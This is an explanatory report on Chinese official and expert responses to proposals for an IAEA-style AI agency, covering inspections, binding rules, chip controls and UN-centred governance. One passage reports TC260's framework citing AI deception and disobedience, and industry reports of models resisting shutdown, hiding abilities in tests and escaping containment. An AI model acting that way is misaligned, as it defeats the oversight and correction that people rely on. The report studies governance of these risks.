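# How China's officials and experts have responded to proposals for an IAEA-style AI agency

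## What is an IAEA-style agency for AI, and what would it ask of China?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna that promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. Since 2023, company executives, scholars and the UN Secretary-General have suggested that AI needs a similar body to set safety rules for the most capable systems and check whether developers follow them. China and the United States lead the field, so a body without China could not give much assurance. Chinese officials, scholars and scientists have been responding to these proposals since July 2023. People who invoke the IAEA often have different parts of its work in mind.

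### What the IAEA does

The IAEA began work in 1957. Under its Statute, it promotes nuclear technology by supporting research, training scientists, sharing technical information and brokering deals in which one member supplies another with fuel or equipment. It also writes safety standards, which apply to its own operations and to projects it assists, and elsewhere only if states ask for them. Most people who mention the agency are thinking of its safeguards, which are the accounting, monitoring and inspection of nuclear material.

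A state under safeguards keeps records of its nuclear material, and inspectors compare the records with what they find on site. The inspectors have broad powers on paper. Article XII of the agency's Statute gives them access at all times to all the places, data and people that the accounting requires, and the state may send an escort only if it does not slow them down. An inspector who finds a breach tells the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, the agency's executive body. The Board calls on the state to remedy the breach and informs every member, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The agency's own penalties are mild. It can cut off its help, ask for the return of material it supplied and suspend a persistent offender's membership privileges.

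Anything harsher depends on other states. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, gives the example of Iran. Inspectors found Iran in violation, and the agency reported it to the Security Council. Sanctions followed, then a negotiated deal, which the United States left in 2018. In June 2026 the European Union complained, in EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), that the agency could not verify highly enriched uranium that Iran had earlier declared. Inspectors can report what they find or what they cannot verify, but governments decide how to respond. China is one of the five governments that can veto a Security Council response.

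Countries that join the IAEA do not automatically have to accept inspections. Under the agency's Statute, safeguards apply to projects the agency assists, and to other activities only when states request them. The general duty to accept inspections comes from a separate treaty.

### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

That treaty is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which governments signed in 1968. Under the text in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, states without nuclear weapons promise never to make or acquire them (Article II) and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material (Article III). In return, they keep the right to civilian nuclear technology, and the other parties promise to help them get it (Article IV). Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament but sets no deadline.

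The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain and France qualified, as did China, which had tested its first bomb in October 1964.

The five states in that group may keep their arsenals whether or not disarmament talks continue, and Article III does not oblige them to admit inspectors. Each can also block any amendment, so nobody can change the 1967 cutoff without China's consent. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field. Of these states, 182 had comprehensive agreements, while India, Israel and Pakistan had agreements covering particular items. The remaining five were the nuclear-weapon states, which let inspectors in under "voluntary offer" agreements. For China and the other four, the agency could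 vouch only for material in "selected facilities", and the terms of their offers allow them to withdraw material from safeguards.

### What Altman, OpenAI and Guterres proposed

The nuclear comparison reached a wide audience on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. Senator Dick Durbin asked how any American agency could deal with AI built abroad. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, another witness, favoured an international agency. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Altman agreed and offered the IAEA as a precedent. He thought the idea could work because the US had leverage through the chip supply chain, the small number of competitive processors for training AI, and its power over the companies involved. He suggested Washington could set standards that other countries "would need to collaborate with". Altman (2023),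 *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, the written version, was more cautious, calling on policymakers to consider licensing "on a global scale" and to examine intergovernmental oversight without mentioning the IAEA.

Six days later, Altman and two OpenAI co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, gave more detail in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for efforts to build superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than even human-level general AI. The agency would have authority over efforts above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute (the chips and data-centre capacity used in training). It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, limit how widely developers deployed a model, and set how securely they had to keep it. Tracking compute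 and energy use might make this enforceable. They also suggested an agreed limit, backed by the new agency, on how fast frontier capability could grow each year. Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would need no licence and face no audit. The agency would deal only with existential risk and leave each country to decide matters such as what an AI may say.

António Guterres, then the UN Secretary-General, took up the idea on 18 July 2023, when he opened the Security Council's first debate on AI. According to the record of the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), he welcomed calls "from some Member States" for a new UN entity and named three models for it: the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Later accounts tend to shorten this to a call for an "IAEA for AI", but the three bodies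 are very different. ICAO sets standards for air travel that national authorities apply, and the IPCC assesses climate research and has no power over anyone. The entity Guterres described would help countries benefit from AI, reduce its risks, and "establish and administer internationally agreed mechanisms of monitoring and governance", but he did not say that it would have inspectors.

Guterres also gave three reasons why governing AI would be complex, all of which count against simply copying the nuclear system. Powerful models are already available to the general public. AI tools, "unlike nuclear material and chemical and biological agents", can move around the world and leave very little trace. And private companies lead the field to a degree seen in few other strategic technologies. Guterres explicitly compared AI with nuclear material only on the point about traces, but the other two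 are also relevant to the comparison. Governments built the first bombs and held the material, whereas an AI agency would arrive after the technology had spread and would have to deal with firms as well as states.

Who sets the rules matters to China as much as what they are. Altman's spoken version relied on American control of chips, with standards written in Washington that others could join. Guterres proposed placing the new entity inside the UN, where China has a permanent seat on the Security Council. Reporters could describe both proposals as an "IAEA for AI", but someone in Beijing could reasonably support one and oppose the other.

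At the AI Impact Summit, an intergovernmental meeting in New Delhi in February 2026, Altman said the world "urgently" needs to regulate AI, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI's Altman Says World 'Urgently' Needs AI Regulation* (2026). He again suggested "something like an IAEA", this time stressing that it should respond quickly to change, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). The US administration, however, might accept voluntary commitments but rejects binding international rules and new governance bodies, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*.

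### Four demands in one proposal

Proposals vary. Wasil describes the usual package as an institution that ensures safe development, sets and monitors standards, and shares AI's benefits around the world. Some versions would add the monitoring of advanced chips, much as the IAEA monitors uranium. Leaving aside the sharing of benefits, which offers China something and asks little of it as a recipient, the package makes four demands that a government can accept or refuse separately:

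1. A standing body, with members, staff and a budget. Example: the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 states founded in Shanghai in July 2026.
2. Binding rules. Example: a ban on training any model above an agreed threshold without a licence.
3. Inspection of data centres and models. Example: foreign inspectors visit a data centre in Inner Mongolia to check that a training run matches what its operator declared.
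4. Control of inputs. Example: an international register of advanced AI chips, with a record of each sale and transfer.

A standing international body, binding rules and inspections don't always go together. The IPCC is a standing body with no binding rules or inspectors. The IAEA inspects a few nuclear sites in China, but China is allowed to keep nuclear weapons, which inspectors look for in other countries.

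A standing body would require the least of China, which would have to send delegates, pay a share of the budget and accept that other members can outvote it. The IAEA's outgoing Board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology for seats on the next Board, along with the leading state in any region that the ten leave out. Most of the remaining members compete for 22 elected seats. If an AI agency followed the IAEA's rules, China would be almost certain of a seat but would have no veto, because the IAEA's Board decides by majority, or by two-thirds on the budget.

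Binding rules would require more of China, because it would legally give up some freedom of action. OpenAI's threshold covers "any effort" above it, which on a plain reading includes state and military laboratories as well as companies. China's censorship rules for chatbots would survive, since OpenAI's proposal leaves speech to individual countries. Where the threshold falls and who can move it would be harder to settle. The NPT's dividing line happened to favour China. Chinese negotiators would want to know whether an AI threshold would freeze an American lead, which could happen even with a capability limit that applied equally to everyone on the day of signing.

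The NPT requires states without nuclear weapons to admit inspectors and exempts the five nuclear-weapon states it recognises. Under OpenAI's proposal, the leading AI developers would be inspected and small ones would be exempt. China, like the United States, would therefore have to accept compulsory inspection of its most advanced AI, something the NPT has never required for its nuclear weapons programme. Foreign inspectors might see model weights (the trained parameters, which are the product itself), training records and the layout of sensitive sites. The IAEA Statute forbids the agency's staff to disclose industrial secrets, and an AI agency could copy that clause, but a country that fears espionage would be unlikely to rely on it.

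Inspectors could also struggle to verify compliance. This is difficult even with uranium, which they can weigh. In 2024, 137 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider information and access. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 of them. In nearly all the others, it was still evaluating whether there was any undeclared nuclear material or activity. An AI model is a file that someone can copy to another site before inspectors can enter the country.

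That is why people keep returning to chips. They are physical, few companies can make the best ones, and a large training run needs a great many of them. Control of inputs would require China to account for its advanced processors, presumably including those its own companies make, and to accept conditions on what it buys. The NPT similarly bars suppliers from sending nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material comes under safeguards, but Article IV also promises access to peaceful technology. Chinese officials who hear "control of inputs" will think first of the US restrictions on advanced AI chip sales to China, which Washington began imposing on its own in 2022, with no treaty giving China anything in exchange.

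### Who speaks for China, and how far they commit it

Chinese responses to these proposals come from people with very different official standing, and foreign coverage often fails to distinguish between them. In September 2026 Liao Fan, who directs the Institute of World Economics and Politics at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state think tank, published a commentary in the state-run *Guangming Daily* supporting AI regulation centred on the UN. ChinaTechNews' *Treat AI Like Nukes* (2026) reported it under a headline in which "Beijing" demanded UN controls, although Liao had written the commentary under his own name.

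A treaty binds China in law once China has signed and ratified it. The closest thing to that in AI governance is the founding agreement of WAICO, signed on 16 July 2026 (China Daily, *Agreement on global AI organization signed*, 2026). Short of a treaty, statements from the top leadership carry the most weight. Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, and its language has shaped how officials below him discuss the subject. But it is a statement of principles, so it is a better guide to what Chinese diplomats will say than to what China would sign.

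The Foreign Ministry sets out the leadership's line in position papers and answers to the press, and China's mission to the UN speaks on the government's instructions. Ambassador Fu Cong's promise that China would work through the UN on major questions of AI governance, reported by China Daily (2026), was therefore a statement of government policy. An ambassador's speech creates no treaty obligation, and the next one may shift the emphasis, but the ministry cannot dismiss it as a private opinion.

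State think tanks are a less direct guide to government policy. Their researchers work for the state and publish in official newspapers, so an article like Liao's is decent evidence that an argument is acceptable in Beijing, and perhaps that somebody there wants it aired, but not that the government has adopted it. University scholars have more room to disagree, and their writing commits the state to even less, though some of them advise ministries. Where they disagree with one another in public, policy may well be unsettled.

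Scientists' views are the easiest to mistake for the government's, since many scientists work for state institutions. In July 2023, for example, the Security Council heard two Chinese speakers. Yi Zeng, an invited expert from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, began by saying that he was giving his "personal view". He warned that AI carries a risk of human extinction and suggested that the Council consider a working group on AI. Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador, spoke later in the same meeting on behalf of his government, and only his remarks, as given in the UN Security Council record, committed China to anything.

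This ranking is a judgement based on cases like these. It reflects how far a statement commits the government, not how well it predicts policy. A scholar with friends in a ministry may know better where policy is going than an ambassador reading out an agreed text.

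## What have Chinese officials said about an international AI agency?

When Guterres opened the Security Council's debate on 18 July 2023, he named the IAEA as one of three models for a new UN entity on AI. Zhang Jun, who spoke for China later in the meeting, neither accepted nor rejected the idea. According to the UN Security Council record, he said that many of the Secretary-General's proposals "deserve our study", but he did not mention the entity or any of the models. Chinese officials have returned to the subject many times since, and have come much closer to an answer on some points than on others.

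### Zhang Jun's five principles

Zhang wanted states to work out guiding principles for AI, and he backed a "central coordinating role" for the UN, which would leave the decisions to governments. He also cited a February 2023 concept paper on security, in which China had offered to promote an international mechanism on AI open to every country. The paper came out three months before OpenAI's proposal, so China's support for some kind of international arrangement did not depend on the nuclear comparison. But in diplomacy, "mechanism" can mean anything from a yearly meeting to a treaty body.

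Zhang then listed five principles: putting ethics first, keeping AI safe and controllable, fairness, openness, and peaceful use. Under ethics, he asked that countries be free to build governance systems suited to their own conditions, stage of development and culture. That is hard to reconcile with a single set of rules for all countries, although a government could accept common limits on the most dangerous systems and set its own rules for the rest. The principle of peaceful use came closest to the IAEA's language. Under it, he opposed using AI to seek military hegemony but proposed no way to check whether anyone was doing so.

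Zhang went into more detail on safety. He asked for systems to warn of risks and respond to them, testing and evaluation throughout an AI system's life, and certainty that no risk would escape human control. He said leading technology companies should make clear who is responsible for what and avoid developing technology that could do serious harm. An international regulator would need to cover all of this. Zhang did not say who would do the testing, whether one country could see another's results, or what would happen to a company that ignored the advice.

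In the UN's English record, Zhang wanted humankind to be able to "press the pause button at critical moments", but the Chinese edition, from the UN Security Council (2023), has *tingzhi jian*, a stop button. China's mission to the UN also wrote "stop" in its own English text, which appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a compilation by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants an international halt to the race to superintelligence. English readers could easily connect "pause" with an open letter from March 2023 that called for a pause in giant AI experiments. Yi Zeng, who addressed the same Council meeting, had signed it. The usual Chinese word for that kind of pause is *zanting*. Zhang was asking that people be able to switch a system off, which a government can want without wanting AI development to slow down.

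Russia's delegate told the meeting that his country opposed supranational bodies to oversee AI, and he doubted that the Security Council was the right place to discuss it. Zhang did not object to such bodies or to the Council discussing AI.

### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Three months later, China put its support for an institution in writing in the Global AI Governance Initiative. Xi announced it on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a gathering of countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme. The same day, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson divided the initiative into three parts: development, security and governance (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). Roughly, development covers every country's equal right to build and use AI, along with opposition to exclusive groups. Security covers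 testing and human control, and governance covers shared norms and an international institution.

The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) contains eleven proposals. In *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, Zhang (2023) asked UN Secretary-General Guterres to circulate the initiative as a General Assembly document. Circulation requires no vote and does not bind any country, including China.

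China proposed a "testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels", with different rules for different tiers of risk. It also said developers should keep AI under human control at all times and build systems that people can review, monitor and trace. An inspector would need those properties too, since nobody can check a model without a record of how it was trained. But neither the English nor the Chinese text specifies who would do the testing, or whether there would be one system for the world or one in each country. Separate national systems would fit better with Zhang's request in July for governance that suits national conditions.

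The last sentence of the Global AI Governance Initiative (2023) states China's support for talks under the UN on setting up "an international institution to govern AI" and on coordinating work on the biggest questions of AI development, security and governance. The Chinese version, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *全球人工智能治理倡议* (2023), is a little warmer, stating that China "actively" supports the discussions. The Chinese noun for the institution, *jigou*, is also the last word of the IAEA's Chinese name, but this is weak evidence that China has a similar agency in mind, because *jigou* is an everyday word for an organisation and the same text uses it for civil groups. The verb *xietiao* (coordinate) is a better clue. In Chinese, coordinating reads most naturally as the institution's own job, whereas an IAEA-style agency would also have to verify.

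Two other differences between the versions affect how far anyone would have to submit to outside authority. In the Chinese text, those who supply AI products abroad should obey other countries' laws and accept their legal jurisdiction. The English text includes only the first obligation. Both obligations apply to suppliers in foreign markets, so neither would help a foreign inspector get into a Chinese data centre. The English text also includes "consensus-based decision-making", while the Chinese text uses only the diplomatic term for consensus, without referring to decisions. An institution that took the English wording literally would give every member something close to a veto, whereas the IAEA's Board can outvote any of its members.

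The clause commits China only to supporting discussion, within the UN, of an institution to govern AI with a very broad remit. It does not provide for inspectors or set limits on what anyone may build, membership rules or a date, so China could honour it and still vote against every proposed design. Nor does it tie the institution to safety checks in particular. It comes at the end of the item on giving developing countries a greater voice, six items after the one on testing. The clause still goes further than Russia had been willing to go in July, and a government that wanted no world body for AI could have left it out.

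### Restatements in 2024 and 2025

In 2024, Chinese diplomats put much of their effort into access to AI. In September, China presented a capacity-building plan at the UN with five "visions" and ten actions. According to the newsletter Geopolitechs, the plan covers AI infrastructure, data, training and safety governance, and centres on the needs of developing countries. *AI is not a cake for a small group of people* (Minlu Zhang, 2024) reports that Fu Cong, Zhang Jun's successor, told the Security Council that December that a small number of countries should not determine how the world governs AI. On military AI, the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning asked for an "open, just and effective mechanism on security governance", according to the state-run Global Times. As in the 2023 concept paper, the word "mechanism" could cover many kinds of arrangement.

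Zhang Jun also spoke that year at a meeting of China's top political advisory body. Zhao reports in *China's UN envoy calls for 'forward-looking' AI research and regulation* that Zhang urged Beijing to invest more in AI and promote rules for it. Zhang cited the United States as a warning because companies control many aspects of the technology there. An agency that licensed and audited companies would address that complaint, but Zhang was discussing China's domestic policy.

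Officials sounded more urgent in 2025. At Davos in January, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned that reckless competition between countries would produce a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. According to MIRI's compilation, he also offered to discuss "robust rules" under the UN. In July, Premier Li Qiang called for a global governance framework with broad consensus "as soon as possible". Less than two years earlier, the Initiative had recommended a gradual approach. Neither Ding nor Li said what the rules would contain.

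Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu told the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025 that it was "duty-bound to assist in global AI governance", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025). He also called the UN the "main channel" for governing AI, a larger claim than Zhang's coordinating role, and said that countries must strictly keep to peaceful use and to security and controllability. The Security Council can impose obligations on every UN member and receives the IAEA's reports of violations, so Ma's remark in principle leaves room for enforcement, although the word "assist" is weak support for that reading.

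The next day, at the launch of a UN dialogue on AI governance, Ma spoke of sovereign equality and of "equal decision-making" for all countries, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025). Ma did not explain how a body in which all countries have an equal say would work alongside the Security Council, where five countries have vetoes.

### Xi's speech and the calls for a slowdown in 2026

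At a conference in Dalian in June 2026, Li Qiang spoke of humanity "losing control" of AI and urged governments not to delay regulation, according to the OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026), whose summary is machine-written. Xi raised the same theme in Shanghai on 17 July, the day after WAICO was founded.

Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, called for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". He said that oversight must be precise and effective, and that people must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In 2023, Zhang had compared AI to a wild horse that might run away from its owners. Xi also compared it to a horse, but to a "fine steed" that gallops with speed and stability, which puts more emphasis on AI's progress.

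Xi said only that "we" should put early-warning systems in place. That could mean an international system, with countries reporting dangerous behaviour in their models to a common centre, or a domestic system in each country. The domestic reading seems likelier, because he didn't say "jointly" there but did in the next sentence, when he asked everyone to "jointly oppose" the overstretching of national security. This is thin evidence, especially in translation. MIRI's compilation includes the passage on monitoring as a promising signal but leaves out the complaint that follows it. Anyone in Washington who hopes to build an agency on Xi's words would have to deal with both the monitoring proposal and the complaint.

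Xi also wanted a "consensus-based global governance framework at an early date". He spoke of the UN's "important role", a milder phrase than his diplomats' "main channel". He praised WAICO but did not mention inspection, a limit on development or a new UN agency. He gave no numbers or deadlines on safety, but made specific promises on sharing AI: 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, application centres with six regional and other groupings, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries.

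On Saturday 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on companies to advance their models more slowly, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed. Two days later, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), by the state news agency Xinhua. Xinhua presented this as a response to the chief executives, but Guo named none of them in the words it quoted.

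On Tuesday a reporter pressed the point, asking about the calls for a slowdown and how China assesses the risks. Guo was milder this time. According to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), he said that the speed of AI made it more important to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control", meaning protective measures in general rather than IAEA-style safeguards. He said that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone, and that China supports the UN as the main channel. Much of the rest came from Xi's speech, including the "inherent and secondary risks" of AI and the "just and equitable system" for governing it. Guo did not say whether China would slow down, whether it wanted others to, or under what conditions it would discuss a slowdown.

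China's technical authorities were worried about some of the same dangers. On the Monday of the fear-mongering remark, TC260, China's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI, released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. In the passages that MIRI quotes, TC260 described a trend towards "recursive self-improvement", in which AI speeds up its own development, and wrote that the possibility of AI outrunning human control "demands attention and vigilance". It listed deception and disobedience by models as risks, and covered industry reports of models that resisted shutdown, hid their abilities in tests or broke out of containment. Guo's first answer is therefore better read as an objection to American executives raising the alarm, or to what he thought they wanted from it, than as a denial of the danger.

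The ministry's position did not change that autumn. On 28 September a reporter asked whether the new China-US AI Dialogue marked a policy shift, and Guo replied that the UN should be the main channel and that China was also willing to talk to Washington (Global Times, *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude*, 2026). On 4 November, while rejecting a British warning about Chinese hacking, Mao Ning said that states should draw up new international rules under the UN on AI's cybersecurity risks (Global Times, *China expresses 'serious concern' over UK's unfounded 'cyber challenge' claims*, 2026). She was more specific than Ding about what the rules would cover, but not about whether they would be binding.

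### Has any official named the IAEA model?

A non-exhaustive search of English and Chinese sources found no public statement in which a Chinese official accepts or rejects the IAEA as a model for governing AI. Any missed remark is most likely to be in the Foreign Ministry's press briefings of June 2023, just after Guterres first backed the idea.

Chinese officials knew of the comparison. Guterres told reporters on 12 June 2023 that he would favour an AI agency "inspired by" the IAEA, and Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported this in *UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body* (2023). Five weeks later, Zhang was in the room when Guterres mentioned the IAEA again. In April 2026 the IAEA took part, as a user of AI, in an event at which a Chinese official supported the UN as the main channel, according to China Daily (2026). Officials may be avoiding the name deliberately, since endorsing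 it would invite questions about inspectors and rejecting it would mean turning down a Secretary-General whose UN-centred approach China likes. Or journalists may never have asked the ministry about it in a way that required an answer.

### How the four demands fare

The record gives different answers to the standing body, binding rules, inspection and control of inputs that an IAEA-style agency would involve.

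| Demand | Closest official position | Answer so far |
|---|---|---|
| A standing body | Support for UN discussions on an institution; founding of WAICO | Accepted in principle, with its powers left open |
| Binding rules | "Robust rules" and a global framework, by consensus | Rules accepted; unanswered whether they would bind |
| Inspection | Testing by level of risk; AI that people can review, monitor and trace | Unanswered |
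| Control of inputs | Opposition to unilateral measures that disrupt the AI supply chain | Refused if one country imposes it; unanswered if all agree to it |

In the Initiative, China opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", an objection to US-style controls on AI inputs. A register of chips that applied equally to American and Chinese data centres would not be unilateral or, on its face, coercive. The official texts don't show whether China would join one.

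Chinese support for binding rules is harder to judge. The closest thing to a test came in September 2026, when Guo's first reaction to rival companies' call for a slowdown was hostile. The call was relevant because an IAEA-style agency might one day enforce a similar limit, such as the yearly cap on capability growth in OpenAI's 2023 plan. But no government had offered China a treaty with equal limits, so his hostility is only weak evidence against Chinese support for a cap.

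Chinese officials have been silent on inspection for longer than on any other issue. Zhang, Ma, Xi and Guo all spoke of keeping AI controllable, but none of them said whether foreigners could check that China was doing so. They have had little reason to, because as long as the United States opposes a new agency, China can support one in general terms without the Americans asking it to let inspectors into a data centre.

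## Why does China want AI governed through the United Nations?

Chinese officials have avoided the subject of inspection, but they have consistently said that the rules for AI should come from the UN. On 24 November 2026 Fu Cong told the Security Council that the UN should be the main channel for governing technology worldwide, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). The officials' reasons are scattered across speeches from 2025 and 2026, but together they form an argument with three premises.

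### The official case

China's argument begins with the claim that AI concerns everybody. Fu told the Council in September 2026 that AI was the common wealth of humanity and should not become a game for rich countries and rich people, Xinhua reported. Ma (2025) said in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* that every country, whatever its size or wealth, has a right to develop AI, to take part in decisions about it and to benefit from the results. These speeches conflate two claims. One is that every state should be consulted because AI affects them all, which few governments would dispute. The other is that every state has a right to develop AI, which is a claim on technology, and Chinese officials put more weight on it. The difference matters for an agency because a government that fears someone else's runaway model would want inspectors at the leading laboratories,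 while one that fears missing out would want chips, training and open models.

Officials also argue that only the UN includes everyone. In *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development* (2026), Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, called it the "most universal, representative and authoritative" international organisation and the system built around it irreplaceable. He has a strong case on membership. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, was the first dedicated meeting on the subject for all UN members, according to the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). But the UN's members are governments, and Guterres pointed out in 2023 that private companies lead the field.

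The last premise is that rules made by a few countries serve those countries. Fu said in December 2024 that China opposed imposing rules on others, according to China Daily's *China's ambassador urges equitable access to bridge North-South divide* (2024). In September 2026 he argued more practically that exclusive "small circles" would split technical standards and leave countries with incompatible systems, hurting smaller states in particular. Jia Guide, China's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose AI products without being forced to take sides, in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). Under that definition, countries could choose to buy from China.

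Sun warned against letting "a few countries or companies" monopolise AI, but China is itself one of those few countries. Fortune (2026) reported that many people at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 hoped middle powers could keep the benefits of AI from going mainly to American and Chinese companies. Chinese officials respond by pointing to what China shares, including open-source models and training courses. This addresses the complaint about access, but it does not show that China would accept rules that other countries wrote for its own laboratories.

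Officials conclude from these premises that the UN should be the main channel. This leaves room for others, such as China's direct talks with Washington and WAICO, which is outside the UN system and which Fu presents as a complement to it. It also leaves open which part of the UN would govern AI. Every state has one vote in the General Assembly, five states have a veto in the Security Council, and the IAEA has its own members and Board but reports to both. Someone could accept China's whole argument and want either an IAEA for AI or only a yearly conference.

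### What the UN route gives China

Developing countries hold most of the General Assembly's 193 votes, and many of them describe AI much as China does. At the Geneva dialogue, Uruguay spoke for the "Group of 77 and China", the large bloc of developing countries with which China aligns itself at the UN. The Group of 77 (2026) called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and the UN the "most legitimate and inclusive forum" for cooperation on it, and asked for full respect for national sovereignty. Developing countries have their own reasons for this position, so the overlap is weak evidence of Chinese influence, but it means that China seldom has to argue alone. The Assembly adopted its two 2024 resolutions on civilian AI without a vote, and its resolutions are not binding, so a majority can help China shape the wording but cannot make the United States comply.

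China also works on these relationships directly. With Zambia, it leads a Group of Friends on AI capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the skills and equipment to use AI. Fu (2026), in *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, counted four open meetings and three workshops in China over two years, with nearly 200 representatives taking part. The scale is small, but according to China Daily, Moses Jeres of Zambia's UN mission said that most African countries lacked computing power above all, and that China's promises in Shanghai on access to it were "of real consequence".

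China showed the same emphasis at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which is best known for its inspections. In its statement on emerging technologies at the 110th session of the OPCW's Executive Council (*中国代表团在禁化武组织第110届执理会议题9“新兴技术”下所作发言*), the Chinese delegation described an AI course in Shanghai for 39 people from 28 countries and warned against turning AI governance into a "rich countries' club". It offered more cooperation on skills but did not mention using AI in inspections or inspecting AI itself.

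It is easy to infer that China values the UN partly for its Security Council veto, but Chinese officials do not advertise this benefit. Ma mentioned China's permanent seat in both of his UN speeches on AI in September 2025, presenting it as a mark of responsibility. The veto would protect China only if enforcement ran through the Council.

Non-interference is a more explicit theme. The UN Charter bars the UN from intervening in essentially domestic matters, except through the Security Council's enforcement measures. Fu appealed to the Charter in November 2026 when he opposed using "technological advantage" to violate other states' sovereignty or meddle in their internal affairs. He presumably had the United States in mind. If applied to an AI agency, the principle would protect China's rules on what chatbots may say. It would still allow inspections that China had agreed to, as the IAEA's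 work at a few Chinese nuclear sites shows.

### The resolution China led in 2024

China's biggest success on AI governance at the UN came on 1 July 2024, when the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/311. China had proposed the draft six days earlier with a group of mostly developing countries, including Algeria, Indonesia and Pakistan, according to the UN General Assembly's *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* (2024). By adoption it had over 140 sponsors. Bloomberg's *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024) reported that the United States was one of them.

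The General Assembly had already adopted an American-led resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI in March, with the backing of more than 120 states, according to Mishra (2024), *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*. China co-sponsored the American resolution. Fu called the two resolutions complementary, describing the American one as "more general" and the Chinese one as about capacity-building, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*.

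In the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), member states resolved to narrow the AI gap between and within countries. They encouraged developed countries, and developing countries able to do so, to offer training, joint research and technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms", which means the owner of a technology can refuse. They also called for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". Fu used that language the same day to criticize a rule the US Treasury had just proposed, which would restrict American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. He told reporters that the rule did not foster an inclusive business environment.

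The resolution addresses safety only in general terms. The Assembly borrowed the American phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy", listed evaluation and testing among the stages of an AI system's life, and recognised that improper or malicious design could pose risks. It excluded military AI. The text does not cover frontier models, loss of control or inspection, and it does not require testing. Nine months earlier, in the Global AI Governance Initiative, China had asked for testing based on level of risk and for human control at all times, but neither is in 78/311.

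China could have led a resolution on any aspect of AI, and it chose access to the technology. However, a resolution on capacity-building does not have to cover frontier safety, and including more contentious material might have prevented consensus.

The resolution also gave the UN a smaller role than Fu suggested. He said that China had wanted to highlight the organisation's central role in AI governance, but member states endorsed a "central and coordinating role in international development cooperation" and an "important role" in building AI capacity.

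### China's conduct at the summits

Since 2023, governments have also discussed AI outside the UN, in one series of summits on AI generally and another on its military use. None of the resulting texts is legally binding.

| Meeting | Subject of the text | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Risks of frontier AI | Joined | Joined |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | Severe-risk thresholds, testing | Attended, did not join | Joined |
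| Paris, February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | Joined | Did not join |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Inclusive, human-centric AI | Joined | Joined |
| The Hague, 2023 (military) | Responsible military AI | Joined | Joined |
| Seoul, September 2024 (military) | Human control, including of nuclear weapons | Did not join | Joined |
| A Coruña, February 2026 (military) | Human responsibility for military AI | Did not join | Did not join |

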